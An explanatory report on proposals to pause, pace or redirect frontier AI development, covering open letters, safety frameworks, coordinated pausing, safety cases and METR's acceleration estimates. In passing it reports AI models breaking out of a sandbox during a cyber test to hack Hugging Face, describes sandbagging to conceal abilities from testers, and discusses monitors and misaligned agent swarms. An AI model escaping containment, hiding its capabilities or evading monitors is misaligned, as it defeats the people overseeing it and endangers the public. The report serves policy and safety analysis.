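# Pausing, redirecting funding and reversible experiments when AI safeguards are insufficient

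## What it means to slow frontier AI, and how the idea developed

Slowing frontier AI means deliberately limiting how fast companies build, test or release frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Only a few companies make them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. These companies use safeguards, which are measures to keep a model from causing harm. When a company or a government judges a model's safeguards too weak, it can slow or stop the work. It can also shift money, staff and computing power from making models more capable to making them safer, or continue only in steps that it can undo. The call to slow or stop reached a wide public in March 2023, mostly from people outside the leading companies. By July 2026, more than a thousand employees of those companies had signed a letter asking for the means to slow or stop the work.

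### How developers build and use a frontier model

Work on a model runs through five stages, and a developer can halt any one of them while the others continue.

Pretraining is the longest-established stage of training. The developer feeds an enormous body of text, code and images through a neural network and adjusts the network's billions of internal numbers (the weights) until it is good at predicting what comes next. The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) describes this as taking thousands of specialised chips running for months. A developer can decline to start such a run, or stop partway and resume later from a saved copy.

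In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts tasks, such as repairing a program. A scoring system grades each attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier* by the AI blogger thezvi, thinks the newest capabilities come mostly from scaling up this training on older computing clusters. If he is right, halting only pretraining would let a lot of progress continue.

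Testing means measuring what the model can do and how it behaves, usually inside a sandbox, a computing environment with no open route to the outside. Testing can also be dangerous. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta are...* that two OpenAI models broke out of a sandbox during a cybersecurity test in July 2026 and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

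Internal deployment is the developer's own use of a model, before or without any public release. Staff use the model to write code and run experiments, so it helps build its successor. Delaying a public launch does not slow this work. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its Claude models were writing more than 80% of its internal code.

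A company can release a model either by running it on its own servers and selling access, which it can later withdraw, or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. Once people have downloaded the weights, nobody can recall them.

The term "pause" is ambiguous unless someone specifies which activity stops. For example, a company can truthfully announce that it has paused a release while its researchers keep using the same model every day.

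### What safeguards protect against

Developers combine several kinds of safeguards. Alignment is the effort to give a model the goals its developer intends. Monitoring means watching what the model does as it works. Security keeps outsiders from stealing the model and keeps the model inside the systems meant to contain it. Limits on misuse include refusals, filters and checks on who may use the strongest features.

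Misuse is one of the two harms that dominate the debate. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale technological risk, warned in its 2023 policy paper that AI could make chemical, biological and cyber weapons cheap for non-state groups to develop. The cyber risk became concrete in April 2026, when, according to Axios, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades.

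The other harm is loss of human control, which could result from misalignment. A misaligned model's goals or behaviour diverge from what its developers intended, possibly in ways that stay hidden until the model has more autonomy. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google DeepMind pointed out in a comment reprinted by thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the...*, that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but cannot yet test whether it will go on doing so when it matters. Misalignment would matter most under recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors, which then do the same. A flaw in one generation could pass to the next faster than people could find it.

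### Three responses to weak safeguards

A pause is a temporary stop to a named activity. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

Redirecting resources lets AI work continue but changes its purpose. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed that American developers reserve a minimum share of their computing power for alignment and safety. thezvi likes the idea but says its obvious weakness is that somebody has to decide what counts as safety work. The proposal appears on a list of ways to slow the frontier, and it belongs there because chips reserved for safety research are not being used to make the next model stronger.

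A reversible experiment is a trial whose effects its operators can stop and undo. The launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is a partial example. According to Nolan, the company delayed the full launch and split it into restricted tiers after US officials raised concerns about the model's capabilities. A company can close a small tier when it sees trouble, but it cannot undo an attack that a customer has already carried out, so this method protects only against problems that show up early.

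Pacing limits how fast frontier capability rises without stopping the work, as a pause would. The AI safety researcher Daniel Eth, quoted by thezvi, compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to declining to bolt a rocket engine on the back. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, says the slowdown he has in mind is temporary and would still leave progress much faster than it is today. Hammond wants what he calls artificial buffers. While people did most of the research, their slowness left gaps between models in which testers and defenders could catch up. Automated research would close those gaps unless someone deliberately restored them.

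A permanent ban has no end point. Hardly anyone in this debate proposes one, though headlines often use "ban" for a prohibition that lifts once developers meet a stated condition. Such a prohibition would be permanent in practice if nobody could ever meet the condition.

### The letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) appeared in the same month as GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted a public, verifiable pause that covered every key developer, and a government moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. During the pause, developers and outside experts were to write shared safety protocols that would make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The list eventually reached 31,810 signatures, although the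 institute admitted that pranksters had added some false names early on.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter asked for a narrower pause than its reputation suggests. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI...* (2023) explained that ordinary AI research and products already on the market could continue. It also suggested measuring a model's power by the amount of computation used to train it. OpenAI had not published that figure for GPT-4, so anyone enforcing a limit based on GPT-4 would have had to get the figure from the company or use a substitute, as the institute's own policy paper did with an outside estimate.

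Some critics thought a six-month pause was far too short. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, wrote in TIME that he had not signed the letter because it understated the danger. He thought the main issue was what happens once AI becomes smarter than people, and he doubted that anyone could predict where the critical thresholds lie.

No pause followed. Six months later, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported that work on advanced AI was still moving rapidly, but credited the letter with making it normal to voice deep fears about the technology. That effect is hard to verify, since millions of people were trying the new chatbots in the same months and might have grown uneasy anyway. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, drew a more useful lesson in remarks carried by Analytics India Magazine: good intentions had not withstood competition. Anthropic's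 founders had left OpenAI because they thought it careless about safety, he said, and two years later they were doing the same thing. He suggested building a pause button in advance, so that stopping would not depend on companies' goodwill.

### The superintelligence statement of October 2025

The institute's next large campaign called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, replacing the six-month limit with two conditions for lifting the ban: broad scientific consensus that developers will proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) dates the statement to 22 October, and Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on...* (2026) defines superintelligence as AI able to outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The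 2025 prohibition concerned systems that nobody had built, whereas the 2023 limit was set just above the level of an existing model.

Signatories disagreed about what the statement called for. One, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal demand for a global ban, in contrast with the temporary pause proposed in 2023. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said it was not a ban or moratorium in the usual sense, only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Both readings fit the text because it leaves open who decides whether a consensus exists.

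The signatories ranged from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, and the count on the institute's site later passed 134,000. The institute also released a US poll in which 64% of respondents wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, claimed that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. That seems to stretch the finding that only 5% support the current, unregulated development. The 64% figure is the relevant one for the statement.

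According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, Dean Ball and other critics objected at the time that the text gave no details of how a moratorium would work. The blogger Scott Alexander and others replied that a public consensus can motivate people to work out the details.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026

Nine months later Ball, by then at OpenAI, signed a letter about that gap, published on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. "Pacing the Frontier" says that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to support international work on the technical means and institutions needed to deliberately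 slow automated AI research.

The signatories did not ask anyone to pause or slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that those he had spoken to want the option to slow down later, backed by a third party, rather than a pause.

On the first day, akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list with 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic accounted for 533, OpenAI for 330, Google for 191 and Meta for 62. The programmer Simon Willison later gave a total of 1,324. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter as companies, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, so it was never purely a message from staff to management.

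According to a tally reprinted by thezvi, which uses staff numbers from LinkedIn, the signatories make up 9.8% of the workforce at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. These shares are small, but the totals include sales and office staff, and employees who did not sign may never have been asked. The signatories' seniority is better evidence of how seriously the companies take the problem than their number is.

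The signatories also differed a good deal in the comments they left, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research before capabilities...*. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he would rather plan than panic. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, would like the laboratories to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in. Micah Carroll of OpenAI said that an internationally coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban, might soon become urgent.

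Outside critics attacked the letter from opposing sides. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI...* collected complaints that China would not wait, that incumbents were trying to shut out competitors, and that the chief executives who signed could simply stop. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called the letter too soft. He argued that security measures and oversight would be futile against machines that had begun to improve themselves in earnest, and that the phrase "emerging risks" let readers think of hacking incidents when many signatories meant human extinction. thezvi agrees that the wording is ambiguous but defends it as necessary to get so many signatures. That is probably true, but it also means the signatures show agreement on preparing to slow down and very little about when to do it.

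### The main camps

Opinion in 2026 falls roughly into four positions:

- Those who would halt until developers can prove safety include Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, who propose an international agreement, led by the United States and China, to stop dangerous capability gains while people keep using today's safe applications.
- Those who would slow down enough for safety to keep up include the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws, who, in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), called on the laboratories to agree a pacing framework immediately.
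- Those who would prepare but not slow yet have the July letter as their common text.
- Those who would not slow at all include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who told the New York Times that tight control of AI would mean "abandoning our values", and others who fear handing the lead to China.

People move between these positions as their view of the danger changes. thezvi opposed forcing a slowdown before the Hugging Face breach but was much less sure a few weeks later. By then, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving had concluded that nobody at a frontier laboratory should be doing capabilities research, even if rivals continue, because each person or company that stops makes it easier for the next to stop. He added that this holds only if the situation is dangerous enough.

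Much of the disagreement, in thezvi's view, is about how fast AI will improve if nobody intervenes. Opponents of the letter expect better chatbots and medicine to arrive quickly, and most signatories want those too. But many signatories also expect automated research to make progress much faster. Hammond guesses that a jump like the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6, which he says now takes three to six months, would come at least every 24 hours. He extrapolates from how often companies release models, which is weak evidence because release dates are a poor measure of how large each improvement is, and he questions whether daily releases make sense. Even if his guess is ten times too fast, the same jump would take ten days.

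## How developers and regulators decide that safeguards are insufficient

Most frontier developers have written down in advance what would make them strengthen their safeguards or stop work. Twelve companies published such documents, usually called frontier safety frameworks, after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. The frameworks center on if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated measure if a stated capability or risk appears. These let a company settle the conditions for slowing down before it has a finished model and a launch date to protect. How well this works depends mostly on whether the company can measure the danger and how firmly it worded the promise.

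### From a measurement to a decision

Suppose a new model might be able to break into computer networks. The developer first measures this ability, for example by giving the model hacking tasks in a sandbox. Staff then compare the result with a threshold in the company's framework. If the model is over the threshold, they assess the matching safeguards, such as whether filters block hacking requests and whether an intruder could steal the weights. Work continues if the safeguards meet the standard for that level. Otherwise, the developer is supposed to stop training or withhold the model until they do.

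*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes two indicators for judging whether safeguards are sufficient. A key risk indicator is a measurable stand-in for danger, such as a model's score on hacking tasks. A key control indicator is a measurable stand-in for how well the safeguards work, such as the share of hacking requests that filters catch. Once the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own. Both thresholds should be based on a risk tolerance, meaning the probability and severity of harm that the company will accept. The company should also be able to explain why controls that reach their threshold keep the remaining risk below that tolerance.

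A company could in principle set its threshold as a level of risk. Aviation regulators cap the probability of a catastrophic failure per flight hour, and a legal risk ceiling would do something similar for AI. But the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* points out that frontier AI lacks the good data and well-understood failure modes that aviation has. Most companies therefore use capability thresholds, such as the ability to give clear instructions for making a lethal and transmissible pathogen. Developers can test for a capability more easily than they can estimate the probability of a catastrophe, although the test doesn't measure how people would actually use the model.

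Regulators have often started from the amount of computation used to train a model. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, and the European Union's AI Act both set thresholds on it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that this measure is appealing because a regulator can estimate it before a training run and verify it afterwards. However, better algorithms have been halving the computation needed for a given capability roughly every nine months. At that rate, a developer could reach the same capability three years later with a sixteenth of the computation, and a fixed threshold would miss a growing number of dangerous models. The article recommends using compute only to pick out models for closer scrutiny.

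### What the companies have promised

Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. For each company on each criterion, they recorded a score, the supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

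Anthropic scored highest of the twelve companies, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%; the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54%, so a good part of the shortfall was avoidable.

Under the study's standard, a company should commit to pausing development or deployment if it cannot bring its safeguards up to the required level. Most frameworks are vague about this. They use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", and don't make clear who makes the final decision or could veto it. Every company also scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. An outsider who read most of these frameworks could not predict whether the company would pause, and would struggle to show afterwards that it should have paused.

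Stelling and colleagues rated only the companies' written frameworks, and a company may act more or less carefully than its framework suggests. Still, the wording has started to matter legally. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. What counts as a violation remains unclear. A promise to consider a pause is hard to break, so the law gives companies some reason to keep their promises weak.

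Anthropic's top score came before the largest change to its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped the policy's pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is a reasonable position, since a careful developer that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But at most one company can have a significant lead at a time. If every developer adopted the same condition, the others could all continue, and no company would have to stop when the leaders were close together. Stelling and colleagues had already found that several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, and they warned that this could weaken standards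 across the industry.

In September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach Critical, the level above High in its framework, for cyber capability. Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI still launched the model within days. The if-then commitment led to a safeguard, restricted access, and OpenAI itself judged that this was enough.

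### Coordinated pausing

A proposal from 2023 tried to deal with the competitor problem directly. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, written at the Centre for the Governance of AI, suggested that one developer's failed test should stop the others too. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails, its developer pauses work on that model and on similar ones.
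3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause similar work.
4. During the pause, researchers contain the model, find out why it failed and add safety measures.
5. Developers resume only when they have reached certain safety thresholds.

The pause would cover ongoing and planned training runs, the release of the model, and the publication of related research. Developers would also restrict access to similar models already on the market. This works only if the weights are private, so the proposal asks participants not to publish the weights of frontier models.

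Alaga and Schuett offered four versions of the scheme, based on public pressure, an agreement among developers, a single auditor who tests several companies' models, or law. They saw antitrust law as a particular obstacle because it may prohibit competitors from agreeing to stop making a product. Having a third party share the news of a failed test might ease that concern.

They left open where the danger threshold should lie. A pause is so intrusive that it should be rare, but a test that misses a dangerous model defeats the purpose. They also left open which models count as similar, which would determine which rivals have to stop. They cited a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". That statement is easy to agree with because "sufficiently" leaves undefined what people are likely to argue about.

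### Safety cases

All of these schemes depend on testers being able to tell when a model has become dangerous, and that has become harder. One reason is saturation, which occurs when models get nearly everything right on a test, so it can no longer distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. Another is that models may recognise a test and behave differently in it. Stelling and colleagues mention sandbagging, in which a model conceals a dangerous ability. Sandbagging is especially bad because it makes a model look safer than it is.

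A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. It shifts the burden of proof to the developer, who must make a convincing argument before work proceeds, whereas under a capability threshold work continues until a test finds danger. The simplest argument is that the model lacks the ability to do serious harm. For a more capable model, the developer has to argue that safeguards would prevent the harm or that the model is unlikely to attempt it. Test results still serve as evidence, so errors in them can make a safety case wrong, but a missing or ambiguous result counts against going ahead.

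In September 2026, OpenAI adopted safety cases for large training runs, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay on the dangers of continuing to scale. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's summary of the essay in *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI would withhold further scaling on its own if necessary, but acting alone would not be enough, and it wanted international coordination to enforce commitments to formal safety bars.

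### Perplexity as a common threshold

Pachocki proposed a way to measure where such a bar might lie in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay he published on 22 November 2026. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a document in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Testers look up the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, take the logarithm, and average over the document:

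$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $x_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $N$ is the number of tokens. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the value of this expression. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

OpenAI's figures come from a fixed sample of the company's own code. The company holds this sample out of training, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains. The probabilities in the table follow from the published figures, assuming natural logarithms.

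| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% | Unknown |

The models differ much more in what they can do than in how well they predict. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be. A perplexity limit would therefore require developers to stop until they understand the model better, without identifying a particular danger. That is a weaker reason to stop than a demonstrated ability to make a pathogen, but the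 limit could stop developers before they have built the dangerous model.

He wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measures, and on what they must achieve before crossing it. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or software check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that he did not specify the first limit or a starting date. The range from 0.68 to 0.70 is an extrapolation, not a proposed limit, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

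On 30 November OpenAI proposed, as company policy, that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. It said the first demonstration should concern monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing, because models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. It also wants limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence even if alignment succeeds, since people might be unable to control something they cannot understand.

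Perplexity has several advantages over other measures. The ordinary benchmarks that developers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely saturated by GPT-4, while perplexity has remained informative across all these models. It is also probably harder for a model to fake, because testers compute it from predictions of ordinary text rather than from behaviour in a staged situation. It also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a compute threshold misses. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Tenobrus, a staff member at the testing organisation METR, who is unsure that perplexity is the right metric for pacing but thinks it is much better than compute alone, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

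The most serious weakness of a perplexity limit is that it covers only pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning made models drastically more capable without lowering their perplexity. If Samuel Hammond is right that the newest capabilities come mostly from reinforcement learning, a developer could stay at the agreed limit while making its models more dangerous. OpenAI therefore wants other measures alongside perplexity, though it has not yet said what they should be or how much they should count.

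Scores are also hard to compare between companies because developers train and test on different data and divide text into tokens differently. A score of 0.76 at OpenAI may correspond to a different number at Google. Pachocki believes that researchers can find ways to convert the scores if companies commit to transparency. That seems plausible, but no other developer's figures are available to test it. Text is also never perfectly predictable, and nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. As models approach that minimum, smaller improvements in perplexity will correspond to larger jumps in intelligence, so even a small error in placing a limit could matter a lot.

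### METR's measurement of progress at Anthropic

One capability companies particularly want to detect early is speeding up AI research, because it shortens the time left for everything else. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. It had access to scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and about fifteen interviews with staff.

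METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026, and Mowshowitz quotes its main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's own combined index of benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it attributed most of the current acceleration to the use of AI, mainly as an assistant to human researchers.

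The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and is 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a report on a little-known website. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further limits that METR acknowledged. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence, since people answered with little effort and a faster employee does not speed up the whole company to the same degree. An acceleration of between 1.3 and 3 still seems the best available estimate, and even the low end is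 a substantial change.

Whether this should have triggered anything is disputed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought by November that Anthropic had crossed the threshold its policy sets for a "dramatic acceleration".

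Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two, while the private version of the same report called it plausible that the factor was above two. The source is a consultant's blog, so the claim deserves some caution. If it is accurate, the public statement was defensible as a best guess but concealed how close the call was. A threshold anywhere near a doubling falls well inside METR's range of uncertainty, so METR's measurement cannot show whether the threshold has been crossed, and somebody has to choose how to treat a result that might be over it. Waiting for better data is risky because, if the pace of progress has doubled, four months of deliberation allow as much progress as eight months used to.

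### Who judges, and when work may resume

At present, the company usually decides whether its own safeguards are sufficient, and it has a financial interest in the answer. Its evidence can also be weak. In May 2026, for example, METR assessed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 carried very little risk of catastrophe from automated research (METR, 2026). The argument relied partly on a staff survey, and METR found that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and one missing answer had been counted as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, and accepted it only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

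The case is a good argument for outside review, because METR caught mistakes that the company had missed or had no strong reason to look for. But a reviewer that depends on the company for access is limited in what it can tell the public. For the November assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a reply included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That is a fair reason to keep the details from competitors, but not from a regulator bound to secrecy. McCandlish also sees the review as support for embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors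 with employee-like access, and he promised a report on where Anthropic stands in relation to its own policy.

Companies can argue that no rule will remove the need for judgement, as OpenAI does about its own proposal. Stelling and colleagues concede that flexible wording may be pragmatic while the science is so uncertain. A rigid rule tied to a poor measure could stop harmless work or let dangerous work through. This is a good reason to allow discretion, but it does not explain why only the developer should exercise it.

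The conditions for resuming work are even vaguer. Alaga and Schuett made safety thresholds the last step of their scheme, but a company that pauses on its own can choose its conditions as it goes along. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. According to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. Outsiders cannot check whether a company is satisfied, and its satisfaction may well depend on what competitors have released in the meantime.

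Pachocki's call for a concrete milestone is an improvement, but it is hard to set a pass mark for a monitoring method that nobody has invented yet. Developers could instead specify what the method has to achieve. For example, testers might train a model to misbehave in known ways, and work could resume once monitors caught a stated share of the misbehaviour with few false alarms. A weakness of this test is that a model might hide its own misbehaviour better than the misbehaviour testers trained into it. OpenAI's proposal lists monitorability as the first condition but sets no such pass mark.

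## When a pause lowers risk and when progress catches up

When a developer pauses because its safeguards are too weak, researchers have to use the time to make the next model safer. Otherwise, the same model arrives later with the same flaws. The delay may even add some danger, because existing models stay in use for longer. The value of a pause therefore depends largely on how much protection a month of safety research adds, which nobody has measured.

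### The argument for an extra year or two

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive argued in September that an extra year or two to work on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong (Amodei, 2026). According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would also use the time for better operations, more testing, and interpretability, which is the study of what happens inside a model. He thinks the need is urgent, and that a swarm of AI agents as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

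Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But in 2023, Holden Karnofsky wrote in *We're Not Ready* that researchers could already learn a huge amount about alignment from the best existing models. (Karnofsky then worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and he disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president.) Amodei's argument also creates a problem for his own proposal, because someone can always say that next year's models would teach researchers more. Slowing down now makes sense only if today's models are similar enough to the dangerous ones for the lessons to carry over. Amodei believes they are, and calls them an almost endless gold mine of insight.

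In a follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but repeated that companies need to slow down. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that proposed reserving compute for safety, replied the next day in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even if AI speeds up their work. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and he would pause AI research and development as soon as possible. Both men think time helps, but they disagree about safety productivity, which is how much a given amount of safety research lowers the danger.

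### State hazard and step hazard

To compare a slow path with a fast one, it helps to treat catastrophe as a hazard. A hazard rate is the chance per month that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the monthly hazards gives a cumulative hazard $H$, and the probability of catastrophe over the whole period is

$$P = 1 - e^{-H}$$

A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of $H = 0.12$ and a probability of about 11%. A 75% probability corresponds to $H = \ln 4 \approx 1.386$. Halving $H$ lowers the probability to 50%, and halving it again gives 29%.

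Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes two sources of danger. State hazard builds up with each month that a model of a given capability exists. For example, the longer people use a model, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard comes with each advance to a more capable model, whose properties nobody yet knows, and doesn't depend on the speed of the advance. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2026), Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner similarly distinguish risk that accrues with time from risk that accrues with progress.

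Suppose a company's current model has a state hazard of 0.01 a month, and the jump to its successor has a step hazard of 0.05. If the jump takes five months, the total hazard is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. If it takes ten, the total is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. Slowing down raises the total hazard in this example because nobody used the extra months to make either model safer.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, states this in general form for a developer whose safety research achieves nothing:

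$$H = \int_0^1 h(F)\,t'(F)\,dF + \int_0^1 k(F)\,dF$$

Here $F$ is capability, on a scale from 0 to 1. The function $h(F)$ is the state hazard per month at capability $F$, $t'(F)$ is the number of months the developer spends per unit of capability gained, and $k(F)$ is the step hazard per unit of capability. Only the state-hazard integral contains time, so a developer that takes twice as long at every level doubles that integral and leaves the step-hazard integral unchanged.

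Gan also quantifies the penalty. A developer that cuts the share of its compute spent on capability research from 50% to 7.7% takes 30 months instead of 18 to make the same progress. If safety research is useless, this slowdown raises the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 80%, a fairly small penalty for a worst case. If safety research is a quarter as productive as Gan assumes and receives 25% of compute, the same slowdown lowers the probability by 15 percentage points. So slowing down can reduce risk even when safety research works only modestly well.

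### How much safety research a fixed limit on danger requires

The paper, a November 2026 preprint by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a single frontier developer from the point where AI fully automates software engineering to the point where AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% probability of catastrophe, which Gan defines as an irreversible loss of human control. The developer's compute doubles every six months. Half of it goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and the rest to customers.

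Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, $S$, which shrinks the hazard of every later model:

$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot{F}\right]e^{-S}$$

The hazard rate $\lambda$ is the sum of the state hazard and the step hazard, which depends on the speed $\dot{F}$ at which capability rises, scaled down by what researchers have learned, $S$. Adding $\ln 2$ to $S$ halves the hazard. When safety research gets its usual 5% of compute, a month of it lowers all later hazard by 8.3%. Giving it all the compute is a 20-fold increase but makes learning only 2.74 times as fast, because Gan assumes diminishing returns. Even at that maximum rate, halving the hazard takes 2.9 months.

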